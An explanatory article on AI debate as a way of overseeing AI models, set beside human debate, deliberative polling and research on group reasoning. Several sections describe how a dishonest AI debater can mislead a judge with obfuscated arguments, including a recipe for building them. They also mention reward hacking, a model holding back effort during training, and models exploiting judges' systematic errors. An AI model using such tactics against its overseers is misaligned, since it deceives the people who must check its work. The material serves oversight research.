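# Human debate and AI debate as ways to settle hard questions

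## What is being compared, and what would count as settling a question?

In structured argument, people put opposing cases on a disputed question under rules they have accepted beforehand. Examples include public debates, deliberative polls and joint experiments by scientific opponents. In 2018, researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing AI systems from causing harm, proposed a similar practice called AI debate. Two AI models argue for competing answers, or one attacks the other's answer, and a judge decides which is right. The judge can be a person or a weaker model. The hope in both human and AI debate is roughly that someone who could not answer a question alone will do better after hearing it argued. Researchers have run experiments on both, but they have often measured different things, and a debate can succeed by one measure and fail by another.

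### One question argued twice

One question in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or supported exploratory research. The correct answer is that it restricted a market. The paper uses this question because few non-specialists know the subject, and because a mistaken general belief, that supersonic aircraft never existed, makes the wrong answer seem more plausible.

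Suppose two people argue the question in front of an audience. One points to aircraft that airlines flew and the rules that limited them. The other describes a decade of studies that never led to a product. Before voting, listeners ask questions and notice who seems confident, who has the better credentials and who gets flustered.

Carro and colleagues assigned the two answers to two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each copy wrote three turns of at most 100 words. Both wrote at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds. The judge chose an answer and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 before reading the debate, and again afterwards. This format removes much of what influences a live audience, because the debaters are equally able and neither has a face or a reputation. The experimenters could also present the same debate with the order of the arguments swapped, to offset any preference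 a judge might have for the side that comes first.

A few researchers have run the same debate procedure with people and with models. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people, mostly members of New York University's debate team, argue questions about science fiction stories that the judge had not read. They then had GPT-4 argue questions from the same collection.

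### How an AI debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described the original procedure as a zero-sum game, in which one model's gain is the other's loss. Both models receive a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads everything and picks the winner, and might be told, for example, to choose the model that said "the most useful true thing".

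Their example is choosing a holiday. One model answers Alaska and the other Bali, and Bali sounds warmer. The first model objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until neither model can add anything that would change the judge's mind. The models follow a single line of objection and reply instead of listing beaches and average temperatures.

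Irving and colleagues let the models choose their answers so that neither would have to defend a falsehood. Many later experimenters have instead assigned one correct and one incorrect answer, which guarantees a disagreement and makes the judge's errors easy to count. Sam Bowman, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, gave another reason in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*: if a model picks a side, nobody can assume that it has picked the one with the best evidence. Bowman compared this to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a looser setup in which one model proposes an answer and a critic may agree or disagree with it.

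The verdict can be a plain choice or a probability. In Bowman's version, a judge may stay at 50–50 if neither side has given a fully satisfactory reason to believe its answer, even when one side has argued better.

Developers can then turn the verdict into a training reward. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, each output receives a score, and training makes the kinds of output that score highly more frequent. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model this way on mathematics problems. The model both solved each problem and criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge never saw the correct answer and did not change during training. Irving and colleagues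 pointed out that after training, the debate can stop at the opening answers, because a user needs only the answer.

Overseers want such a procedure because ordinary training depends on someone being able to tell good work from bad. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines scalable oversight as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback when human judges have limited skill and time. The term also covers methods for solving that problem, including debate. Buhl and colleagues have in mind research tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days. Kenton and colleagues mention summaries of very long documents and the logs of coding agents. A supervisor who cannot redo such work might still be able to follow an argument about where it went wrong. The case for debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

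To find out whether the opponent adds anything, experimenters need a comparison without one. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, in which a single model or person argues for one answer, which has a 50% chance of being wrong, while the judge asks questions. They doubled the consultant's word allowance so that the judge could read as much argument per round as in a debate. They meant consultancy to represent the worst case of training on human ratings, in which raters cannot distinguish true from false and a model learns to sound truthful. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy also resembles everyday use, since a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge.

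Consultancy is rather easy to beat, though. A consultant who must defend the wrong answer half the time will mislead some judges, so debate can look good merely by misleading fewer. Elasky and colleagues therefore preferred open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for its own answer. Other experimenters record what the judge would have answered without help. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether debate improved the judge's answers or only avoided the harm done by a misleading consultant.

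### The human methods

In an Oxford-style debate, two sides argue for and against a set motion, answer questions from the audience and make closing remarks. The audience votes before and after. According to Open to Debate's *What Is The Oxford-Style Debate Format?*, the side with the greater change in its share of the vote wins.

A deliberative poll begins with an ordinary survey of a random sample of the public. Participants then receive balanced briefing materials. They meet, usually for a weekend, to discuss the issues in small groups with trained moderators and to question competing experts. They then answer the original survey questions again. James Fishkin devised the method in 1988, and Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* presents the changes in opinion as the conclusions the public would reach if it had the chance to become better informed.

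An adversarial collaboration is a joint study by researchers who disagree. The Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania, following the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, asks them to state each other's positions fairly, design a test that both sides agree in advance is fair and could change their minds, and publish the result together, whatever it is.

### Agreement, accuracy and changed minds

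When people say that a debate "worked", they may mean that the parties came to agree, that an onlooker became more accurate, or that onlookers changed their minds. The supersonic question shows that each of these can happen without the others.

In a hypothetical audience of 100, 50 listeners hold the correct answer before a debate. During the debate, 20 of them switch to the wrong answer, and 20 of the other 50 switch to the correct one. Forty people have changed their minds, but the audience is as accurate as before, and the speakers have not changed their positions.

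Suppose a judge gives the correct answer a probability of 60 percent before the debate and 90 percent after it. The speakers still disagree and the judge would have voted the same way both times, but the judge's estimate has improved. Michael and colleagues used a score that reflects this improvement. It is the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gives the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round the judge asked for. Without the deduction for rounds, this judge's score rises from about −0.74 to −0.15, where zero is perfect.

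The two speakers can also come to agree without reaching the right answer or changing the listeners' minds. They might carry on talking in the corridor and both settle on exploratory research, which is wrong, while the listeners keep their original opinions. When the disputing parties' own beliefs move towards each other, this is called convergence, and by itself it is no evidence that they have reached the truth.

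Real debates can also produce a verdict without bringing the two sides to agreement. Scott Alexander describes one on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Saar Wilf, whose project Rootclaim had concluded that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, accepted a $100,000 bet with Peter Miller, to be settled by debate before judges acceptable to both. The judges favoured a natural origin. Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim’s COVID-19 Origins debate results*, rejected their reasoning, complaining that they had averaged his cautious numbers with Miller's extreme ones. Nobody can score the verdict, because there is no independently known correct answer to compare it with. In science, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, found that participants in such collaborations rarely abandoned their original theory, though many came away with a better understanding of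 the problem.

Even changed minds are hard to count from vote totals. In one debate on globalization that Open to Debate describes, the share of the live audience against the motion rose from 45 to 61 percent. The organisers concluded that 16 percent had changed their minds, but 16 points is only the net movement. If some people crossed in the other direction, more than 16 percent moved, and some of the movers may have been undecided at the start. Undecided voters also allow both sides to gain, as in a debate about millennials described in *Conversational flow in Oxford-style debates* (2016), where one side gained 20 points and the other 5. Under the scoring rule, the side that gains more points wins even if most of the audience still doesn't support it, so a side that climbs from 20 to 35 percent beats one that goes from 60 to 65.

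| Method | Do the parties agree? | Does an onlooker become more accurate? | Do onlookers change their minds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-style debate | No measure | No measure | Yes, through votes before and after |
| Deliberative poll | No measure; participants have no assigned side | Only if the survey includes factual questions | Yes, for the participants themselves |
| Adversarial collaboration | Yes, if the parties report their views afterwards | No measure | No measure |
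| AI debate experiment | No measure | Yes, where there is an answer key | Only if the judge answers both before and after |

### Four reasons why a question is hard

Whether anyone can measure accuracy, and what it would mean to settle a question, depends on why the question is hard.

Sometimes the evidence exists but the judge has not seen it. The answer to the supersonic question, for example, is on record, but most people have not seen it. Experimenters create a hidden-evidence setting by letting the debaters read material that the judge cannot. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the stories were about 27,700 characters long, and the debaters could reveal at most 1.8 percent of an average story in each round, in quotations that the software verified. A debate settles such a question if it brings the judge to the answer that the full evidence supports, which experimenters can check.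 But a good result may come more from the debaters finding the right passages than from their arguments. Bowman noted that if a debate about a story goes on long enough, the debaters will have quoted all of it, and the judge can ignore their arguments and read the story.

In other cases the judge has all the material, but the reasoning is too long to check. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. One model says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, the other defends the lemma, and they narrow the dispute to one inference simple enough for the judge. Some very hard questions can be checked by computer. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that in November 2026 several independent programs verified a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis,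 a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Where no program can check the reasoning, a debate has to find a step that a person can judge, and Bowman conceded that the method fails if even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human.

Another difficulty arises when the decisive evidence does not exist yet. Debaters asked which of several untested molecules will work against a new disease can compare the chemistry and the record of similar drugs, but the trial that would decide the matter has not taken place. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin toss, where debating whether the coin landed heads is not useful if nobody ever reveals it. Even an ideal judge will call a fair toss correctly only half the time. In such cases, argument can at most produce a well-judged probability, which later events may allow someone to score. People may also be unsure whether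 the evidence exists. A decisive record of how COVID-19 began might be in a file somewhere, or might never have existed.

Finally, the dispute may be about values. The passport objection to Bali is a matter of fact, but whether warm beaches are better than Alaskan scenery depends on what the traveller wants. Irving and colleagues admitted that someone could trust debate to tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs but doubt it for complex moral questions, and Buhl and colleagues left value judgements out of their proposal. Even if moral questions have correct answers, which philosophers dispute, no experimenter has a set of answers that all sides would accept. Settling a dispute about values therefore has to mean something like agreement, or a decision that the losers are willing to accept.

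Many public questions are hard in several of these ways at once. In 2009, participants in a deliberative poll in Poznań, Poland, considered who should manage and pay for a football stadium after the 2012 European championship. The answer depended partly on accounts that few residents would have read, partly on how many people would use the stadium in years to come, and partly on whether a city ought to spend public money on football.

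## Why should a debate favour the true answer?

Irving and colleagues argued that lying is harder than telling the truth in a debate, even though the debate rewards whichever side persuades the judge. A false answer conflicts with the facts somewhere, so anyone who defends it must eventually say something else that is false, and the opponent has to expose only one of these statements. Irving and colleagues did not think this would hold for every subject, and said that experiments would have to establish where it does.

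In AI debate, exposing one falsehood is enough to win. A debater may ignore nine of the opponent's arguments and win by refuting the tenth, whereas a team in competitive debating loses credit for every point it leaves unanswered. An AI debate can therefore be short and keep to a single line of argument, as the one about the holiday did, although the full case for an answer is a huge tree of points, objections and replies. Irving and colleagues compared this to the board game Go. A novice cannot say which opening move is best but can count the score at the end of a game, and one game between two very strong players is good evidence about their opening moves.

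"AI safety via debate" tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a simple image classifier, until it had seen six. One program always argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The honest program won 88.9 percent of these debates, whereas a judge shown six random pixels named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of debate, because the judge chose between only two digits in the debates but among all ten when shown random pixels. The result also depended on making the dishonest program name its digit in advance. When it could change its answer during the game and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit, the honest program won only 74.4 percent of the time.

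### Narrowing a dispute to one number

Irving and colleagues used the example of counting prime numbers to explain how a debate narrows, and it also works on a small scale. There are 25 primes between 1 and 100. Suppose a debater claims there are 26, and the judge does not want to test a hundred numbers. The rules require the debater to split the range in two and give a count for each half. The judge checks that the two counts add up to 26. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the counts must be wrong. The opponent points to a half with a wrong count, and the debater has to split that half in the same way.

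| Range in dispute | The liar's counts | What the opponent challenges |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 15 in 1–50, 11 in 51–100 | 51–100, which has 10 |
| 51–100 | 6 in 51–75, 5 in 76–100 | 76–100, which has 4 |
| 76–100 | 2 in 76–88, 3 in 89–100 | 89–100, which has 2 |
| 89–100 | 1 in 89–94, 2 in 95–100 | 95–100, which has 1 |
| 95–100 | 1 in 95–97, 1 in 98–100 | 98–100, which has none |
| 98–100 | 1 in 98–99, none at 100 | 98–99, which has none |
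| 98–99 | none at 98, 1 at 99 | 99 |

The liar now has to maintain that 99 is prime. The judge divides 99 by 3, sees that it isn't, and the debate ends. The liar could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere in the range, but would then have had to defend a false claim about another number. Doubling the range adds only one more split, so a dispute about the primes up to a million would take about 20 splits. If the first debater had said 25 and told the truth throughout, the opponent would have had no false claim to challenge.

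### What the complexity result says

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the work of solving them grows as the question gets longer. A method runs in polynomial time if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. They treat this as a rough test of whether a method is practical. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time procedure and asked which problems it could decide with different kinds of help.

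Without help, the judge can decide the problems in a class called P. If one model may propose a solution for the judge to check, the judge can decide problems in NP. A completed sudoku, for example, is quick to check even if it was slow to find. Adding a second model extends the range of problems the judge can decide. The first model's answer then stands only if it can make a statement x such that the judge H accepts the answer to question q whatever reply y the second model gives. In symbols, this is ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Each extra turn adds another ∃ or ∀. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These include counting the primes below an enormous number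 and playing Go perfectly when the number of turns is limited.

If both sides play optimally, a judge with modest powers can get the right answer to problems it could never solve alone. Irving and colleagues called this an analogy and did not expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE. The proof also makes assumptions that may not be true of real debates.

The argument that debate favours the true answer assumes perfect play by debaters with unlimited computing power. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) objected in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate needs two models of equal ability, one of which is truthful, and that developers may not be able to count on either condition. Using two copies of the same model makes the debaters equally able but doesn't guarantee that either is honest.

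The proof also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake. People tend to accept a bad argument when they already believe its conclusion, and one line of debate may not be enough to change their minds.

Finally, the debate has to end in a claim the judge can check, and the judge has to know how that claim bears on the original question. In the prime example, the counts add up. But many real conclusions rest on several weak pieces of evidence, and refuting one may leave the conclusion as likely as before. Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent could attack only overconfidence. They admitted that people often find such arguments hard to judge.

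### Errors that neither side can find

In 2019 a team at OpenAI tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about physics puzzles that the debaters understood and the judges found confusing. In one puzzle, judges had to decide whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with clever judges who spent about an hour on them.

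Dishonest debaters avoided awkward questions and exploited vague words. One said that when the air escapes from an iceberg, its displacement increases and the water spills over. The displacement increases only if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, and an increase would make the water spill only if the term includes the air. The debater switched meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked. The team responded by limiting each round to a single claim and adding cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent that has not seen the later rounds. A debater who changes meaning then gives inconsistent answers, which the other side can quote. In the complexity analogy, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to a larger class, NEXP.

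A more serious problem remained. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often produce an obfuscated argument, a long argument containing an error that neither side can find with reasonable effort.

They illustrated it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. Suppose a liar claims that it has no prime factors because there are none below some number X and none above X. The opponent knows that at least one half of this is false, but would have to factor RSA-2048 to be sure which. The opponent can only guess, and must guess again each time the liar splits the range. The debate will almost certainly end at a small range that contains no factor, and the judge will find the liar's last statement true.

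This time, narrowing the dispute led the judge away from the error. It exposed the lie about the number 99 in the first debate because the opponent could count the primes in each half and so knew which half to examine next.

Barnes and Christiano thought a judge might see through this trick, because an honest debater could explain that testing for primes is much easier than finding factors. The physics debates worried them more. They could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. In their recipe, the debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about a 50 percent chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim should sound like something an honest person would say and, if assumed true, should support the answer. After doing this many times, a debater with a wrong answer has many plausible statements,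 some of them false, and does not know which.

Judges cannot protect themselves by distrusting long arguments, because honest arguments are long too. Whether a long argument is honest or flawed, the other side makes the same complaint, that there must be a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano mapped two honest arguments, and each had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. If a judge is 96 percent sure of each of 30 independent claims, and the conclusion needs all of them, the judge should be only 29 percent sure of the conclusion. At 99 percent for each claim, the figure is 74 percent. Spot checks do not help much either. If one step in a thousand is wrong, a judge who checks one step at random will miss the error 999 times out of a thousand.

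Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only the arguments that the debaters have enough power to check thoroughly. They thought this would exclude much of what experts know. A physicist's years of experience may give her good reason to be 90 percent sure of an answer, even if she can't write down a chain of steps that a layperson could verify.

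### Writing everything out, or estimating where the error is

One reply is to make the debaters write out the whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives rules under which an honest debater can win with little more work than solving the problem takes, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. Because every step is written down, the honest debater can find the bad one. The judge checks a fixed number of steps, no matter how long the argument is. The paper's example is a model that drafts legal contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. A human rater would see a few sentences of each contract, and two competing models would do the rest of the checking.

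The drawback is that a model must be able to produce the complete reasoning in a form that a careful person could have checked. Obfuscation stops being a problem only because the debaters give up the shortcuts that made the original proposal attractive.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes another approach that keeps the shortcuts. One model, the prover, answers the question and breaks its argument into parts. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a part and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and that part becomes the subject of the next round. The prover scores if it has the direction right, and scores more the larger the estimator's error. The middle rounds are scored by checking whether the estimator's new probabilities are consistent with its earlier ones. In the last round, the judge decides.

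The estimator doesn't have to find the flaw. Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither model can identify it. The estimator can treat exactly one part as false, with each equally likely, and so give each part a 90 percent chance of being true and the whole claim no chance. The part the prover picks will probably be true, so the estimate will be off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover splits that part into ten again, the next error will be about one point. The prover gains very little because it cannot identify where the estimator is badly wrong. Under the original rules, the dishonest debater would have won.

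Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that an estimator can do this against any dishonest prover with computation comparable to the prover's, as long as each round has only a few parts. The guarantee covers average rewards over many debates, so a judge may still get an individual case wrong.

An honest prover also needs the argument to be stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts must not add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if, when each part has a probability of up to ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong at the same time to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study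 has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the conclusion about the majority has at most a 20 percent chance of being wrong. For an argument with ten steps that all have to be right, ρ is 10, and the same 5 percent doubt about each step could mean a 50 percent doubt about the conclusion.

Without stability, a dishonest estimator could reject a true ten-step argument by taking 10 points off each step, and the honest prover could never show an error larger than 10 points. The rules therefore reject true arguments of this kind along with false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues described this as a loss of usefulness, not safety. They also corrected a mistake in the original 2025 paper's definition of stability that had made the main theorem wrong.

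How much this solves depends on how many true answers have stable arguments. In a discussion of the 2025 proposal, Beth Barnes, who had led the human experiments, praised the mathematics but said it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Her original problem was telling long honest arguments from long dishonest ones, and a procedure that rejects both does not solve it. Irving agreed. Brown-Cohen and Irving had shown that stable arguments exist when enough independent evidence supports a conclusion, but they did not know if a judge could recognise independence. This matters because three reports that support a claim are much weaker evidence if they all took it from the same source.

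Chen and colleagues showed that under a similar condition, the judge may not need an opponent. If a result would stay the same even when a small share of the human judgements behind it were wrong, one model can present its work and the judge can check a random sample. If the result would stay the same with 1 percent of the judgements wrong, the judge needs on the order of a hundred checks, however many judgements there were.

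### Whether training finds the honest strategy

These proofs show that honest play would win, but training still has to produce models that play honestly. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on multiple-choice questions about long passages. They started from small Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and used larger commercial models to check the final claims. They updated the estimator after every batch of debates to make its probabilities more accurate, and updated the prover after every fifth batch.

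Neither the estimator nor the prover improved much. The smallest estimator's accuracy hovered around 60 percent, and the prover's average reward stayed mostly below zero. The larger models did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the prover's sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50 percent at every level, although it had access to the passage.

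Guan and Hou did not think this refuted the theory, but they thought the problem was structural and not just caused by small models. Their evidence doesn't settle whether it is structural. The prover hardly changed from its starting point, so the experiment gives little evidence about what a well-trained prover would do. The debates were also too shallow for serious obfuscation, which the experiment did not measure. The experiment does show that writing down the right rewards is not enough to make models learn from them.

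*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives theoretical grounds for the same concern. It studies debaters who have to discover from the verdicts what the judge accepts. In some problems, opposing debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. The paper also shows that, in some problems, a learner that would make d mistakes with a perfect judge makes on the order of d × k mistakes if the judge errs k times.

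Buhl and colleagues set out what a developer would have to establish before relying on debate to show that a model is safe. The developer would need evidence that the model did not hold back during training, for instance by never trying good counterarguments, so that training could not reinforce them. The debate rules would have to defeat obfuscated arguments, which in their version requires stability. Human judgements would have to be reliable enough on the questions judges see. The model would also have to keep training while in use, and work only where a few errors could not cause a disaster. They did not think anyone could yet make a strong case of this kind. They expected judges' random errors to average out and worried mainly about systematic ones, which a model could learn to exploit. Lechner and colleagues' result is less reassuring, but it allows the errors to fall in the worst possible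 places.

### What the judge has to be able to check

In every version of the theory, the debate ends with a small question that the judge answers correctly. In the first debate, the question was whether 99 is prime. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a dispute over a large piece of software that comes down to which version of a library the company is running, which a person can quickly look up.

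When evidence exists that the judge has not seen, a debater can show the relevant passage, which the judge can check if they can trust that it is genuine. The reading-comprehension experiments with verified quotations work this way. When the reasoning is too long to check in full, the judge can check a single step instead, provided the reasoning breaks down into steps that a person can follow and one of the debaters can find the faulty one. This is not always possible. Barnes and colleagues dropped a question about the odd behaviour of slinky springs because videos showed what happens but nobody on the team could explain why. Buhl and colleagues had a similar worry about research judgement, which people acquire from many examples and may not be able to defend step by step.

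If the decisive evidence does not exist yet, the judge cannot check it to settle the debate. Debaters arguing over the untested molecules might agree on every fact about similar drugs and still disagree about the new ones, and narrowing the dispute further cannot supply the missing trial result. Judges cannot settle disputes about values by checking evidence either, because two judges can state opposite preferences without either being mistaken.

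When evidence is missing, a debater may still be able to show that it is missing. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that nobody could do better in the time available. They saw that this would be hard to get right. If admitting ignorance always wins, debate is useless, though overseers would soon notice. They might not notice the opposite failure, in which a debater confidently answers a question that nobody can settle and the opponent cannot convince the judge that nobody can settle it.

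## Do people who argue find the right answer when there is one?

Psychologists have studied whether groups recognise a correct answer once a member proposes it, using problems whose answers the experimenters know. Patrick Laughlin, who ran many of these experiments, distinguished problems whose answer one person can prove to another, such as an equation, from matters of judgement, such as which of two paintings is better. Many problems fall in between. A problem's demonstrability is how far someone with the correct answer can prove it to people who did not find it.

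In 1986, Laughlin and Ellis set out four conditions under which a group member who has found the right answer can show the others that it is correct. The group must agree on a system for solving the problem, such as arithmetic or logic, and must have enough information to solve it. The members who have not found the answer must understand the system well enough to recognise a correct solution. The member who has found it must have the ability, motivation and time to explain it.

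A group needs fewer correct members to reach the right answer when that answer is easier to demonstrate. One is usually enough for a mathematical problem, a pattern psychologists call "truth wins". On matters of judgement, groups tend to follow the majority. Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991), in *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, studied a case in between, in which people had to work out a rule from examples. Groups of four found correct rules about as often as the second-best of four people working alone, which suggests that a correct member usually needed support from another member. But the groups did as well as the best of the four at avoiding rules that did not fit the evidence.

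The difference makes sense, because examples can rule out one answer without establishing another. If 2, 4 and 8 all obey an unknown rule, we can rule out "odd numbers", but we can't tell from those examples whether the rule is "even numbers" or "powers of two".

### Four cards and a marriage puzzle

The best-known demonstrable problem in this research is the Wason selection task. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must decide which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other" is true.

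Many people choose A and 4, but the correct answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Turning over the 4 can't show that the rule is broken, because the rule allows any letter behind an even number.

Moshman and Geil found in 1998 that 10 to 20 percent of people solved the task alone, and 70 to 80 percent solved it after discussing it in small groups. Later experiments found smaller but large gains. In Maciejovsky and Budescu's *Collective Induction Without Cooperation* (2007), the success rate was 9 percent for individuals and 50 percent for groups. They also replaced discussion with auctions in which participants competed for money, and people learned as much as in cooperating groups. So people do not need to share a goal to learn from each other. However, Maciejovsky and Budescu thought the payoffs were part of the reason, because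 participants could tell from their earnings how well they had done, and the judge of a debate usually gets no such feedback.

Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tested whether groups do well simply because the people who are right sound more certain. They used written arguments, which carry no tone of voice or facial expression. In one of their puzzles, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Most people answer that they cannot tell without knowing whether Linda is married, but the answer is yes either way. If she is unmarried, the married Paul is looking at her, and if she is married, she is looking at the unmarried Patrick.

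Trouche and colleagues showed each participant an argument against their own answer. Of the 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer, 65 changed their minds, and 62 of those could then correctly explain the right answer. None of the 19 who had understood the puzzle gave up the right answer. People who had been very sure of the wrong answer were about as likely to change their minds as people who had been less sure.

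The researchers then changed the puzzle so that "cannot be determined" became correct, and showed people the same arguments. Only one of the 26 people with the correct answer abandoned it. The argument for "yes" had persuaded people in the original puzzle because it was valid there.

In the version closest to an AI debate, participants read an argument for each answer. Five of the 55 people in the analysis had solved the puzzle beforehand, and all five kept their answer. Of the other 50, 21 switched to the correct one. The share who were right rose from 9 to 47 percent. That is a large improvement, but although the puzzle takes only two sentences to explain, more than half of the participants still got it wrong.

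Live discussion worked better. When Trouche and colleagues gave the puzzle to students in groups of three to five, all 11 groups in the analysis that had a correct member adopted the correct answer. In five of them, a single member persuaded peers who all agreed on the wrong answer. In four of the 11, the most confident member had been wrong. The researchers had excluded one group that rejected the correct answer on the grounds that widowers and people in civil unions might be neither "married" nor "not married". That group understood the logic but did not accept the terms of the puzzle, so it did not meet Laughlin and Ellis's condition that members agree on a system.

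Confidence has mattered more in other experiments. Trouche and colleagues describe a 1997 study by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems. When the more confident partner was right, all 24 pairs gave the right answer, but when the more confident partner was wrong, seven of 12 pairs gave the wrong one. Aramovich and Larson later found that people who were the only ones with the right answer often kept quiet if they were unsure of it. AI debates with assigned sides avoid that particular failure because one model has to argue for the correct answer regardless of its confidence.

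### Facts that only one person knows

In these puzzles, everyone can see all the information. Groups do much worse when each member knows something that the others do not.

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three fictional candidates for student president. Candidate A had the most good points. In some groups, every member read all the facts about every candidate. In others, the researchers divided the facts so that each member saw only a quarter of A's good points but all of the bad ones.

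| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Full description | 8 good, 4 neutral, 4 bad | 4 good, 8 neutral, 4 bad |
| What each member read | 2 good, 4 neutral, 4 bad | 4 good, 5 neutral, 1 bad |

Psychologics call this arrangement a hidden profile. The group together has the facts that favour A, but each member has reason to prefer B. The students knew that their descriptions might be incomplete and that others might have different facts. They could have put together the full description by telling each other what they had read.

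Only 18 percent of the 38 groups with divided facts chose A, compared with 83 percent of the 18 groups in which everyone had read everything. In groups with the arrangement in the table, support for B rose from 61 percent of members before the discussion to 75 percent afterwards, so members moved towards agreement on B even though their combined information favoured A. All seven groups that chose A despite the divided facts had at least two members who preferred A from the start.

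Stasser and Titus argued that a fact four people know is more likely to come up than a fact one person knows, and that people mostly mention facts that support the candidate they already prefer. After the discussions, members of the groups with divided facts remembered more good points about the winner, most of which they had read beforehand.

Stasser and Titus said that A was the "best" candidate only on the information available, not the correct answer. Before the discussion, a third of the students who had all the facts preferred someone else. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes gave their task a correct answer by assigning each characteristic a point value and paying participants for choosing the candidate with the most points. Their groups still found the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

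Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies, which test how groups decide when the relevant facts are divided among their members. These groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had every fact, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing in a naturalistic group decision-making task*. In *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021) report that, in the same analysis, groups that pooled more of their members' unique facts made better decisions, with a correlation of 0.56 (1 would be a perfect relationship).

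However, people can miss the right answer even when they have all the facts. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave individuals part of the information about some job candidates, and then the record of a discussion that included every fact. These readers still hardly ever found the best candidate. They had formed a preference from the partial information, and it influenced how they judged the new facts.

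People are also less likely to find the right answer when they know what others prefer. Nicholson and colleagues describe experiments by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt in which 61 percent of people solved a hidden profile when they didn't know the other members' preferences, and 28 percent when they did. In face-to-face groups, 40 percent succeeded if they exchanged facts before preferences, and 7 percent if they exchanged preferences first. An AI debate begins with the answers, but a judge with no earlier opinion may be less vulnerable to this effect than a group member who has already chosen.

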